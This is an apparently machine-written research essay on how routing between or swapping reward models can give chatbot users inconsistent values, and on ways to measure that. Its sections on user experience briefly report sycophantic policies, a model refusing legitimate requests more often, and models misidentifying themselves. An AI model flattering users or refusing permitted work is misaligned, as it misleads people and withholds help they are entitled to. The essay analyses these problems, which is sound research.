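A system's average performance may not reveal such swaps. Nguyen and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection on tasks with long documents. On questions about a single document, choosing a reward model at random scored 34.8 and using the highest-ranked model scored 35.1. The scores were 35.2 and 35.8 on questions about several documents, and 31.6 and 34.3 on summaries. As with equal accuracy, averages can be this close even when the models make very different choices for individual prompts.

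### Routing by topic

A developer might use the first reward model to score answers about writing and the second to score answers about relationships. A single policy trained on these scores learns a different model's values for each subject. It gives the candid answer 82% of the time when asked about writing and the gentle answer 82% of the time when asked about relationships.

Many requests belong to more than one topic. "Review this poem about my divorce" looks like a request about writing, while "My divorce has been hard and I wrote this poem about it, what do you think?" looks more like one about relationships. Both ask for feedback on the same poem, but the wording can change which priorities apply. A trained policy may shift gradually between them, because it is a single network and what it learns about one topic affects its answers on related ones. In best-of-n selection, a classifier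 that chooses the reward model would switch abruptly from one to the other as its confidence that the topic is writing dropped from 51% to 49%. Weighting both models' scores by that confidence would avoid the jump, since the weights would barely change.

People may well want candour about their writing and gentleness about their relationships, in which case choosing the reward model by topic gives them what they want. But the match between topic and reward model can also be accidental. For example, the supplier that won the contract for prompts about writing may have happened to have annotators who valued candour.

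### Choosing the most accurate reward model

Recent systems choose reward models by expected accuracy instead of at random or by a fixed rule. Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter uses a two-stage process to pick one of four reward models for each pair of answers.

Before policy training begins, all four reward models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers from two preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench. A small language model then learns to predict, from the prompt and both answers, which reward models will match the dataset's label. It learns mainly from pairs that one reward model got right and another got wrong.

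During training, the router keeps an estimate of how useful each reward model is for different kinds of pairs, along with its uncertainty. For each new pair, it samples a usefulness value for every reward model from these estimates and picks the model with the highest value, so it still tries models whose usefulness is uncertain. The chosen model labels the pair, and the policy trains on that label. If the policy's training loss on the pair is low compared with the rest of the batch, the router raises its estimate of that reward model's usefulness.

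On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, BayesianRouter's policy won 63.2% of comparisons against the starting policy. The policy from the best single reward model won 61.9%, and the policy from random swapping won 58.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 75.7%, 74.5% and 73.5%, in the same order.

Accuracy has a clear meaning for a mathematics problem, but for the poem it can only mean agreement with whoever labelled the data. Suppose each annotator pool is unanimous on trade-off prompts and each reward model has learned its own pool's preferences perfectly. If 60% of the labels on these prompts come from the first pool, the first reward model will be 60% accurate and the second 40%. These figures reflect only the share of labels each pool supplied, but a router trained to maximize accuracy would send every trade-off pair to the first model. If instead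 the first pool had labelled all the prompts about writing and the second all those about relationships, the router could reach 100% accuracy by learning the topics. The topic of a prompt would then determine which pool's values the system applied, even though nobody had decided that it should.

Wu and Lu tested the first stage on its own, using only pairs that at least one of the four reward models got right. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, the router's choices were correct 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, whose labels come from elsewhere, the router had almost no lead (87.9% against 87.7%). The router may have partly learned which reward model agrees with HelpSteer3's annotators, but unfamiliar prompts could also have reduced its lead.

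The signal in the second stage raises a different concern, which is that an early accident could settle which group's values the policy learns. The loss on a pair is low when the policy already favours the answer that the reward model chose. At the start of training, the policy favours neither answer, so both reward models' labels for the poem would give the same loss. Once the policy leans towards candour, a label favouring the candid answer gives a lower loss than one favouring the gentle answer. The router would then call the first reward model more often, making the policy more candid still. LASeR's selector uses the same kind of signal. No known experiment has looked for this effect, and the signal does carry some information about accuracy on labelled data. In a simulation on RewardBench 2, the second stage alone chose correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for random choice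 and 87.7% for always using the best single model.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose how answers are scored. The system, built on GPT-5, identifies the task behind each prompt and checks its library for a suitable scorer. If it finds none, it either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model or writes a program that checks answers directly, for example by running code against test cases. It adds the new scorer to the library after an automatic check.

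Feng and colleagues trained two policies with RLAR on mathematics, programming, translation and general conversation. The average score across all tests rose from 37.8 to 41.7 for a Llama model and from 29.1 to 47.2 for a Qwen model. With GPT-5 as the only judge, the averages were 39.9 for the Llama model and 45.9 for the Qwen model. Most of the improvement came from tasks with checkable answers. On general conversation, where values matter more, the Llama model's score fell from 69.0 to 67.0, while the Qwen model's rose from 71.7 to 74.8.

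A separate test of the choice of reward model used 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one right and three wrong answers. The candidates were the 50 highest-ranked reward models of the standard kind, which output a score.

| Method | Prompts passed |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Random choice for each prompt | 78.4% |
| Choice by GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Average score of the top 2 models | 87.4% |
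| Average score of the top 10 models | 77.9% |
| Average score of all 50 models | 51.5% |

Much of the very poor result for averaging in the last row may come from the way the test works. Feng and colleagues averaged raw scores, so a reward model whose scores run into the tens can outweigh many whose scores stay close to zero. The pass mark is also demanding. They turned the four scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum, and the right answer had to get more than 50%. If the three wrong answers tie, the right one has to lead by at least 1.1 points. Averaging models that disagree shrinks the lead, so an average can put the right answer first and still fail. The test is therefore a good argument against averaging scores without first putting them on a common scale, but only a weak argument against averaging in general.

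GPT-5.1's advantage came from the categories for precise instruction following, mathematics and factual accuracy. On safety, the category closest to a question of values, its choices passed 96.2% of prompts, while the best single model passed 97.1%. GPT-5.1 chose partly by reading descriptions of the reward models, so the annotators' values could influence its choice only where a description mentioned them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that RLAR is vulnerable to misleading descriptions.

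### How choosing pair by pair can create a cycle

A single reward model always ranks answers consistently, because its scores are numbers. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. A router that picks a reward model for each pair loses this guarantee. Suppose three reward models rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If the router uses the first model to compare A with B, the second to compare B with C, and the third to compare C with A, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

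| Pair | Reward model used | Its ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | First | ABC | A |
| B and C | Second | BCA | B |
| C and A | Third | CAB | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no answer is best even though each reward model is consistent. A majority vote would produce the same cycle, because two of the three models agree with each verdict in the table. Pair-by-pair routing can create a cycle with only two reward models, where a vote would give ties. For the poem, the first model prefers the candid answer to the compromise and the compromise to the gentle answer. If the router uses the second model to compare the gentle and candid answers, the gentle one wins, which completes the cycle.

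If the three pairs appear equally often in the training data, the labels cancel and the policy learns nothing about which answer is best. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how often each pair appears. If the comparison of A and B appears twice as often as each of the others, the best-fitting scores rank A first, with C 0.42 points behind it and B 0.84 points behind it. With a β of 3, a policy that was initially equally likely to give each answer would then give A 73% of the time, C 21% and B 6%, even though every label comparing A with C favoured C.

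Vojnović shows that when policies keep training on comparisons with one another's current answers, and no answer beats all the others, training pushes the policies away from any single answer they come close to settling on. Averaged over time, their behaviour is a mix of several answers, and no single answer could beat that mix more than about half the time.

In best-of-n selection, a cycle can make the winner depend on the order of comparisons. If the system compares two answers and then compares the winner with the third, the third answer wins. C wins when A and B go first, A wins when B and C go first, and B wins when C and A go first.

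No known study has measured how often routing produces cycles. They are possible in BayesianRouter because Wu and Lu draw six answers to each prompt and form four pairs, which can go to different reward models. If they formed the pairs at random, about 18% of prompts would have three answers that are all compared with each other. Using one reward model for all the answers to a prompt prevents cycles within that prompt, but the next prompt may still go to a reward model with different priorities.

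## What does a user see?

A user might get frank advice in one answer and comfort in the next, or a refusal followed by help with the same request. Two users might get opposite advice about the same problem, or a chatbot's priorities might change after an update. Swapping reward models could cause any of these, but so could several more ordinary causes, and a user can rarely tell which one is responsible. As of 2026, no known study changes only the reward model behind a chatbot and records what users notice. The closest evidence on the fourth condition, that the difference shows in the system's answers, comes from cases where the whole answering model may have changed.

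### One conversation, two policies

With a β of 3, the two café reward models produced a frank policy, which gives the frank answer 95% of the time, and a warm policy, which gives it 18% of the time. Suppose a chatbot picks one of these policies at random for each message.

The user has a steady job and four months' savings. They describe their plan for the café and ask whether it is good. The frank policy answers that the rent is high, that two competitors are on the same street, and that the savings may run out before the café makes a profit. The user then asks whether to resign on Friday. If the frank policy answers again, it advises them to keep the job until they have saved more. If the warm policy answers, it tells them that it is natural to be nervous, that they have clearly prepared carefully, and that they should trust themselves. When the user mentions that their partner is worried,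 the frank policy would agree with the partner about the savings, while the warm policy would suggest ways to win the partner's support.

The warm answers don't contradict any fact in the frank one, but they give the flaws less weight. The user could easily conclude that the chatbot had reconsidered the flaws and no longer thought them serious, when it had not reconsidered them.

The warm policy receives the text of the conversation, including the frank answer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that a model that takes over a conversation can't use the previous model's internal representations, which depend on that model's weights, so it has to build its own from the text. The warm policy may still sound much like the previous model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that continues another model's conversation picks up that model's style, so software that normally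 recognises models from their writing often misses the switch. Tian did not test whether it also picks up the other model's priorities. The frank answer might also make the warm policy franker than usual, which would make the change smaller than in separate chats.

In separate chats, the chance of a reversal is easy to calculate. Suppose the user asks about the café twice, in the same words.

| Source of the two answers | Chance that one is frank and the other warm |
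|---|---|
| Frank policy both times | 9% |
| Warm policy both times | 30% |
| Either policy, picked at random each time | 49% |
| One policy that gives the frank answer 57% of the time | 49% |

The last two rows match because random routing between the two policies also gives the frank answer 57% of the time. However often the user repeats the question, they can't tell from the answers alone whether there are two policies or a single policy that gives both answers.

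The other patterns depend on when the system switches between policies. If it assigns a policy to each user, two friends with the same plan get consistently different advice. If it replaces one policy with the other overnight, everyone's advice changes at once.

### When ChatGPT switched models

OpenAI's GPT-5 launch in August 2025 introduced many people to routing, with ChatGPT choosing between faster, cheaper models and slower ones that were better at reasoning. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes complaints about the loss of control and of favourite models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected that different models were answering parts of the same query, producing subtle contradictions, but he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying users. It also let people choose between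 automatic, fast and slower "thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

This is only loosely comparable to swapping reward models. The models also differed in size and how much they reasoned, and many users were upset simply because GPT-4o was gone, so their anger doesn't show that they noticed inconsistent values.

A closer case followed in September 2025, when OpenAI began testing a safety router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It decided message by message, and the switch was temporary. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the feature off and that it was unclear when switches happened. According to The Decoder,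 a technology news site, users could find out only by asking ChatGPT which model was active. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that messages showing signs of acute distress went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning.

Under such a system, one model could answer the café user's question about rent and another a message about panic attacks. But OpenAI chose the second model because it was meant to handle distress better, so the company was not treating the two as interchangeable. The models also differed in much more than their reward models, and none of these accounts compares the priorities in their answers.

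ChatGPT now switches between models automatically less than it did. While GPT-5.5 was the default, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described it as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that one model would give both quick and deeper answers on the Plus and Pro plans. The company didn't want moving between the two to feel like switching to a different model with its own tone. During the later rollout of GPT-6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that the quickest setting on these plans would not change thinking levels for complex requests, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI later removed that sentence without saying that safety switching had ended, so it is unclear whether it continues. The model can also change when a user reaches a limit. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, people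 who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance get GPT-5.6.

### When the service changes overnight

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports the best measurements of what a user sees. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day through ordinary customer interfaces. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each configuration scored the long-term effect of each of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5.

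| Scores compared | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 for the two Opus settings |

Three changes in the services shifted the scores, with little or no trace in the interface. On six days, Sonnet gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgements changed on exactly those days. Opus was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its scores differed from then on. An occasional user would have had little chance of connecting a different answer to these changes.

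Vasilyev couldn't see whether the companies had changed the model, its hidden instructions or its access to web search, and no evidence links the shifts to reward models. The results are also some evidence against frequent reversals. The configurations came from three companies, which presumably used different preference data, yet two different configurations gave an action opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons. Agreement was much weaker on a few divisive actions, such as the reshaping of the federal judiciary, which received scores from −5 to +5. Reversals might be more common in personal advice, where candour can conflict with comfort, but Vasilyev didn't test it.

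Companies announce some of these changes. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its answers more measured, but kept the model's name. GPT-6.2 reached paying ChatGPT users in November. Citing OpenAI's documentation, Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that the model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often and keeps more closely to OpenAI's default behaviour, even when users are allowed to depart from it. A request that worked one week could therefore fail the next. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the outgoing model consider its replacement inferior. These changes affect the whole model, and the reward model may have little to do with them.

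Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, tried to measure such reactions in 22,411 Reddit comments from around the release of GPT-5. Words about betrayal appeared in 1.2% of comments and clustered around model updates, and the average sentiment score fell from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1. This evidence is weak because AI models did much of the research and only 937 of the comments came from before the release. Words about trust appeared in 13.9% of comments, but the method counts words, so "I don't trust it any more" would presumably count as trust. Shang and Liu also sent test questions to nine models and found that GPT-5 had no warmth, but its answers had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, so most of them were probably empty or cut off.

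Chat logs give a better idea of how people adjust. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined how users phrased their requests before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled by the time they left GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 it began to vary about as much as a new user's. These users had chosen to switch models. If a system switches policies without telling its users, they have no such cue to start exploring again and may keep relying on habits that suited the earlier policy.

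The experiment in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) comes closer to isolating a single cause. It replaces the model behind an AI agent, keeps everything stored outside the model fixed, and tests whether the agent still complies with a commitment. However, it doesn't measure what users notice, and the new model differs from the old one in more than its reward model.

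### Other explanations for a change of priorities

Chance alone can reverse an answer, because language models normally pick each word at random from a range of likely ones. Vasilyev cites an audit in which three chatbots answered questions based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of the prompts.

Small differences in the prompt also affect scores. Vasilyev's two daily prompts were identical, but the order of the 40 actions changed from one day to the next. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the new order.

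A single policy may also change its answers to suit the user. If the café user first sounds doubtful and then hopeful, a sycophantic policy will agree both times. Some chatbots adapt to users by design. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, simulated a chatbot that measures eight features of the user's style, such as informality and sentence length, and adjusts its own style to match. Without limits on the adjustment, its style changed erratically. Smoothing and capping the changes raised the similarity between its successive messages from 0.54 to 0.88 (1 means identical style), but weakened its match with the user by 17%. Such limits also cut abrupt changes of tone by almost two thirds. Brandt's simulations show how one chatbot can seem to have several personalities, but they concern style and don't show that its values change.

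The subject of a conversation can have a similar effect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three open models acting as an ordinary assistant with their activity when playing other characters, such as a ghost or a bard. The researchers used the difference as an axis for tracking a model during a conversation. They had other AI models play the user in chats of up to 15 turns. The tracked models stayed close to the assistant end in chats about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical ones about AI.

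This drift was less gradual than the word suggests. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. A single policy might therefore change character within one message when the café user turns from rent to their fear of failure. But the axis doesn't measure candour or comfort, so Lu and colleagues don't show that this particular change would occur.

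Earlier conversations can also affect the response a user gets. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. Two people could send the same request to the same model, and only the one whose earlier chats had raised a concern would get a refusal.

Different observations would support each explanation:

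| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Identical requests in fresh chats on the same day already vary this much |
| Wording | Answers to each wording are stable, but differ between wordings |
| Agreement with the user | The advice reverses when the user expresses the opposite opinion |
| Effect of the conversation | The change disappears when the user asks again in a fresh chat |
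| Notes from earlier chats | The change disappears in an account with no history |
| Different answering model | Fresh chats with identical wording change on a particular date, or whenever a particular model answers |
| Different reward model | Policies that differ only in their reward model show the same change |

*PICon* (2026) applied the fresh-chat test to chatbots that play characters, repeating basic personal questions in a new session. Consistency scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 across systems. A system with a low score changes its answers between sessions even without a long conversation to influence it.

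Users can run some of these tests, but in ordinary use several causes change together. When the café user begins to write about fear, the subject, wording and emotional tone all change, and a safety router might change the model too. A single reversal is also weak evidence of routing. If one policy gives the frank answer 70% of the time, two identical requests will get opposite answers 42% of the time. With random routing between the frank and warm policies, the figure is 49%, so one reversal should raise the odds of routing, relative to that single policy, by only about 17%.

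A user can ask the chatbot which model is answering, but the reply may be wrong, since Tian found that some models misidentify themselves. Even if the reply is correct, the user still won't know which reward model trained the policy, or which one picked the answer in best-of-n selection. Only the developer has the records and the separate policies needed for the last test in the table.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) shows that a chat's text can leave out information that helps users understand a chatbot's behavior. In the experiment, 246 people predicted how a chatbot would behave and then judged its behavior. Some saw a display of six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, which the researchers calculated from the model's internal activity. They did modestly better (about 0.36 standard deviations)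 than people who saw only the chat. The model did not change during the experiment.

### How users could be harmed

Unpredictable answers are a problem even if each one is defensible. The café user can't adjust for a chatbot's tendency to comfort if that tendency is inconsistent. They may also act on the latest answer, believing it replaced the earlier ones.

Users are treated unequally when the service sends them to different policies. One person is told that their savings are too low, and another with the same plan and savings is told to trust themselves. Neither can see the other's answer, so both may be satisfied with the service. Random routing gives everyone the same chance of reaching each policy, but their advice still differs. Keeping each user with one policy would make that person's advice more predictable, but the inequality would last.

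Loss of trust has the most evidence, which comes from complaints about ChatGPT's routers, but much of the anger in those complaints was about control and secrecy. One user quoted by TechRadar complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". Loss of trust is also not always a harm, because users are right to trust any single answer less if a chatbot's advice depends on which policy happens to answer.

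Resubmitting a request lets users choose the values they want. Suppose the café user wants encouragement and asks up to three times in fresh chats. The frank policy alone would give at least one warm answer 14% of the time, while random routing would give one 82% of the time. The user can stop at the warm answer, so the result resembles sycophancy even if neither policy was trained to flatter. Resubmitting also removes most of the stricter policy's effect on refusals. If that policy always refuses a certain request, the other always helps, and the system picks between them at random, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time.

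### Human advisers differ too

Demanding that a chatbot never vary would be unreasonable. Two good business advisers might also disagree about the café, and hearing both could help the user. Individual people aren't perfectly consistent either, as the PluriHarms ratings of reworded requests showed.

But someone who consults two advisers knows that there are two, and can ask each for reasons and make allowances for the one who is always optimistic. The café user can't make those allowances, because both kinds of advice come under one name and in much the same style. A helpline where callers speak to whoever is free is a closer comparison, but callers usually hear a different voice and can ask whether a colleague told them something else. A reward model can also have a wider effect than one adviser, since its leanings can affect every request that the system sends to it.

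Telling users when a different policy is answering would partly address this objection, because they could treat the advice as a second opinion. But which users heard about the savings before resigning would still depend on chance.

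## How can the inconsistency be measured?

The simplest measurement is to have every reward model score the same answers and count how often two models order a pair differently. Interpreting the count is harder, because models trained on identical data also disagree and most answer pairs involve no conflict of values. An audit therefore needs prompts that force a trade-off between values, baselines for chance and for ordinary human disagreement, new labels from both annotator pools, and a check on the answers users receive. This audit would test the second and fourth conditions, that reward models learn their annotators' differences and that the differences show in the system's answers. No known study has carried out all of these steps.

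### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. They preferred answers they could check because people's preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety prompts conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices suit a test of competence, but they exclude most of the prompts on which two annotator pools would conflict.

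Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The score predicted results in reinforcement learning less well. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward models matched the policy's base model and training prompts.

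An average can also hide large differences. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, one built on Gemma and one on Qwen, scored 75.8 and 75.5 overall, but 82.6 and 67.4 on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If similar averages can hide a 15-point gap in a skill that the benchmark tests, they can also hide a difference in values that it doesn't test. Other machine learning models have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal accuracy on ordinary test data often behaved differently on targeted stress tests, even when they differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

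Reward model rankings can change completely when researchers deliberately test the models on answers they disagree about. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models. For every two models, the researchers selected the ten answer pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each. The reward model with the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results came last, agreeing with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. The Gemma model that scored 75.8 in those results came first, with 91.6%. But Claude has preferences too, so the experiment shows only that the ranking depends heavily on the test items and the judge.

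### Two models and four answers

Suppose model A and model B score four answers to the question about the café:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and warm | 2 | 12 |
| Frank but cold | 1 | 10 |
| Warm but evasive | 0 | 11 |
| Vague | −1 | 7 |

Four answers make six pairs. The models order five of them the same way and disagree on one, the frank but cold answer against the warm but evasive one, so the disagreement rate is 1/6, or 17%. That pair is also the only trade-off, since in every other pair one answer is at least as frank and as warm as the other. The disagreement rate on trade-offs alone is therefore 100%.

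Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, here 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, τ equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, so only one of the two needs reporting. Christian and colleagues used τ to compare rankings in their exhaustive token search.

Both measures depend only on order, so arbitrary constants in the scores and differences in scale don't affect them. But they count the reversal of a near tie as heavily as the reversal of a strong preference. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of one model that assigns two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another that assigns them 0.51 and 0.49. The models choose different options even though their probabilities are almost the same. Reward models are also least reliable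 on near ties. According to *Artificial Hivemind*, their scores track people's ratings much less closely when people consider the two answers about equally good.

The size of the gaps matters for the Pearson distance. Subtracting each model's average leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for model A and 2, 0, 1 and −3 for model B. The correlation and the distance are then

ρ = 7 / √(5 × 14) = 0.84

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2) = 0.29

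The 7 is the sum of the products of the two models' values, and 5 and 14 are the sums of their squares. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated scores, 0.71 for unrelated scores and 1 for exactly opposite scores.

Correlating two models' scores across several prompts requires first subtracting each model's average score for each prompt. Suppose model A scores two answers to one prompt 10 and 11 and two answers to another prompt 0 and 1, while model B scores the same answers 11 and 10, then 1 and 0. The models disagree about which answer is better for both prompts, but their raw scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both models score the first prompt's answers higher. Subtracting the averages changes the correlation to −1.

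None of these measures shows whether the user would get a different answer. Models A and B both put the frank and warm answer first, so swapping one for the other in best-of-n selection would not change the answer the user gets. A model C that scored the answers 11, 12, 10 and 7 would have the same disagreement rate, τ and Pearson distance from model A as model B has, yet it would put the frank but cold answer first. An audit should also record how often the top answer changes.

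The Pearson distance also misses differences in scale. If another model's scores were three times model A's, the distance between the two would be zero. But if β is 1 and the starting policy gives each answer equally often, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on model A's scores would give the frank and warm answer 64% of the time, and one trained on the tripled scores would give it 95% of the time.

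### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. They usually consider a series of actions, such as a robot's moves through a maze, each of which earns a reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which route is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the robot enters a place and subtracts it when the robot leaves. A designer might use it to encourage moves towards the exit.

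Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that both changes leave at zero. It removes shaping by subtracting average rewards, then computes the Pearson distance over a chosen set of moves. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward is lost by following the best policy for one reward function when the other is the right one:

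loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the right function's rewards, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. K is larger if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the chosen set.

To remove shaping, EPIC has to use a reward function's scores for some moves that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward function's scores for these moves may be arbitrary because it wasn't trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to keep to moves that are possible or nearly so. In the paper's simulations of navigation and a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

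*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

| Measure | Differences that leave the distance at zero | Proven limits on lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and shaping | An upper limit for the best policies |
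| DARD | Scale and shaping | None |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, and differences that average out over an action's random outcomes | Upper and lower limits on the worst case for any two policies |

Because of the lower limit, a large STARC distance always means that some choice between policies would lose a lot of reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower limit for every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem because researchers calculate it for one environment. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments. Lost reward correlated at 0.86 with a STARC distance and at 0.78 with both EPIC and DARD.

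The choice between EPIC, DARD and STARC hardly matters in the much simpler case of a single question and answer. The prompt is the starting point, the answer is the only action, and nothing follows it, so shaping just adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt. All three measures remove that constant by subtracting the prompt's average score. For the four answers about the café, weighted equally, EPIC and DARD both equal the Pearson distance of 0.29. The most common version of STARC gives 0.57, but only because EPIC's formula halves the result.

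The theory has a stricter definition of equivalence than identical rankings. Skalse and colleagues note that two sets of scores rank all mixtures of options the same way only if adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number turns one set into the other. This matters because a policy is a mixture of answers. Suppose one model scores the four answers 2, 1.9, 0 and −1, and another scores them 2, 0.1, 0 and −1. The rankings are identical, so τ is 1. But the first model prefers always giving the frank but cold answer (1.9) to giving the frank and warm answer half the time and the warm but evasive answer the other half (an average of 1.0). The second model prefers the mixture, because it scores the frank but cold answer only 0.1.

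The guarantees are less useful in practice. For the four answers, where K is 4 and γ is 0, EPIC's limit on the loss is at least 20 points, although model A's scores span only 3 points. The guarantees also cover only reward, but RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, which makes the scale of the scores matter. An audit should therefore report each model's typical score gap alongside any distance. The full versions of the three measures could be more useful for long conversations, where one answer affects what the user asks next.

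Any of these measures can fail if the test data has poor coverage. Gleave and colleagues showed this by adding a false goal to a maze, worth more than the real one, at a spot that most test moves never reached. The EPIC distance between the altered rewards and the true ones was 0.017 on random moves and 0.00005 on an expert's moves, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on the altered rewards had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true rewards. A test set with few trade-off prompts could hide a difference in values in the same way.

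Distances estimated from samples also need a reference point. In a simulated robot task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions whose true distance was zero, probably because sampling noise always adds to the total. The estimate for opposite reward functions was 1.71. The equivalent pair correctly had the smaller distance, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that its two functions were very different.

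### How many choices depend on the model?

Researchers who study algorithms for decisions such as lending call it "predictive multiplicity" when equally accurate models reach different decisions about the same people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines two measures of it. Both compare a baseline model with every competing model whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of decisions that at least one competing model would change.

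In the simplest example in "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification", four models each classify 75 of 100 cases correctly, but any two of them differ on 50 cases. The discrepancy, which is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to another model, is therefore 50%. The ambiguity, which is the share of cases whose prediction depends on the choice of model, is 100%. In a widely studied dataset on reoffending, switching from the best model to one only 1% less accurate changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

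Neither measure was designed for reward models, but both are easy to adapt. The baseline is the reward model now in use, the competing models are the others that the system might use, and a decision is the choice of the top answer to a prompt:

discrepancy = largest share of prompts on which a single competing model picks a different answer from the baseline

ambiguity = share of prompts on which at least one competing model picks a different answer from the baseline

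Suppose an audit compares a baseline model with three competing models on ten prompts. The first competing model changes the top answer on prompts 1 and 2, the second on prompts 2 and 3, and the third on prompt 4. Discrepancy is 20%, because no single model changes the top answer on more than two prompts. Ambiguity is 40%, because four prompts have a top answer that at least one model changes. Discrepancy is more useful to a developer who plans a single replacement, while ambiguity is more useful to a developer who lets any of the models score any request.

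Both measures describe worst cases. If the system picked one of the four models at random for each request, and the models that differed from the baseline on prompt 2 all gave the same answer as each other, a user who sent the same prompt twice would get different answers about 16% of the time. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so comparing the ambiguity of a system with three reward models to that of one with ten is misleading.

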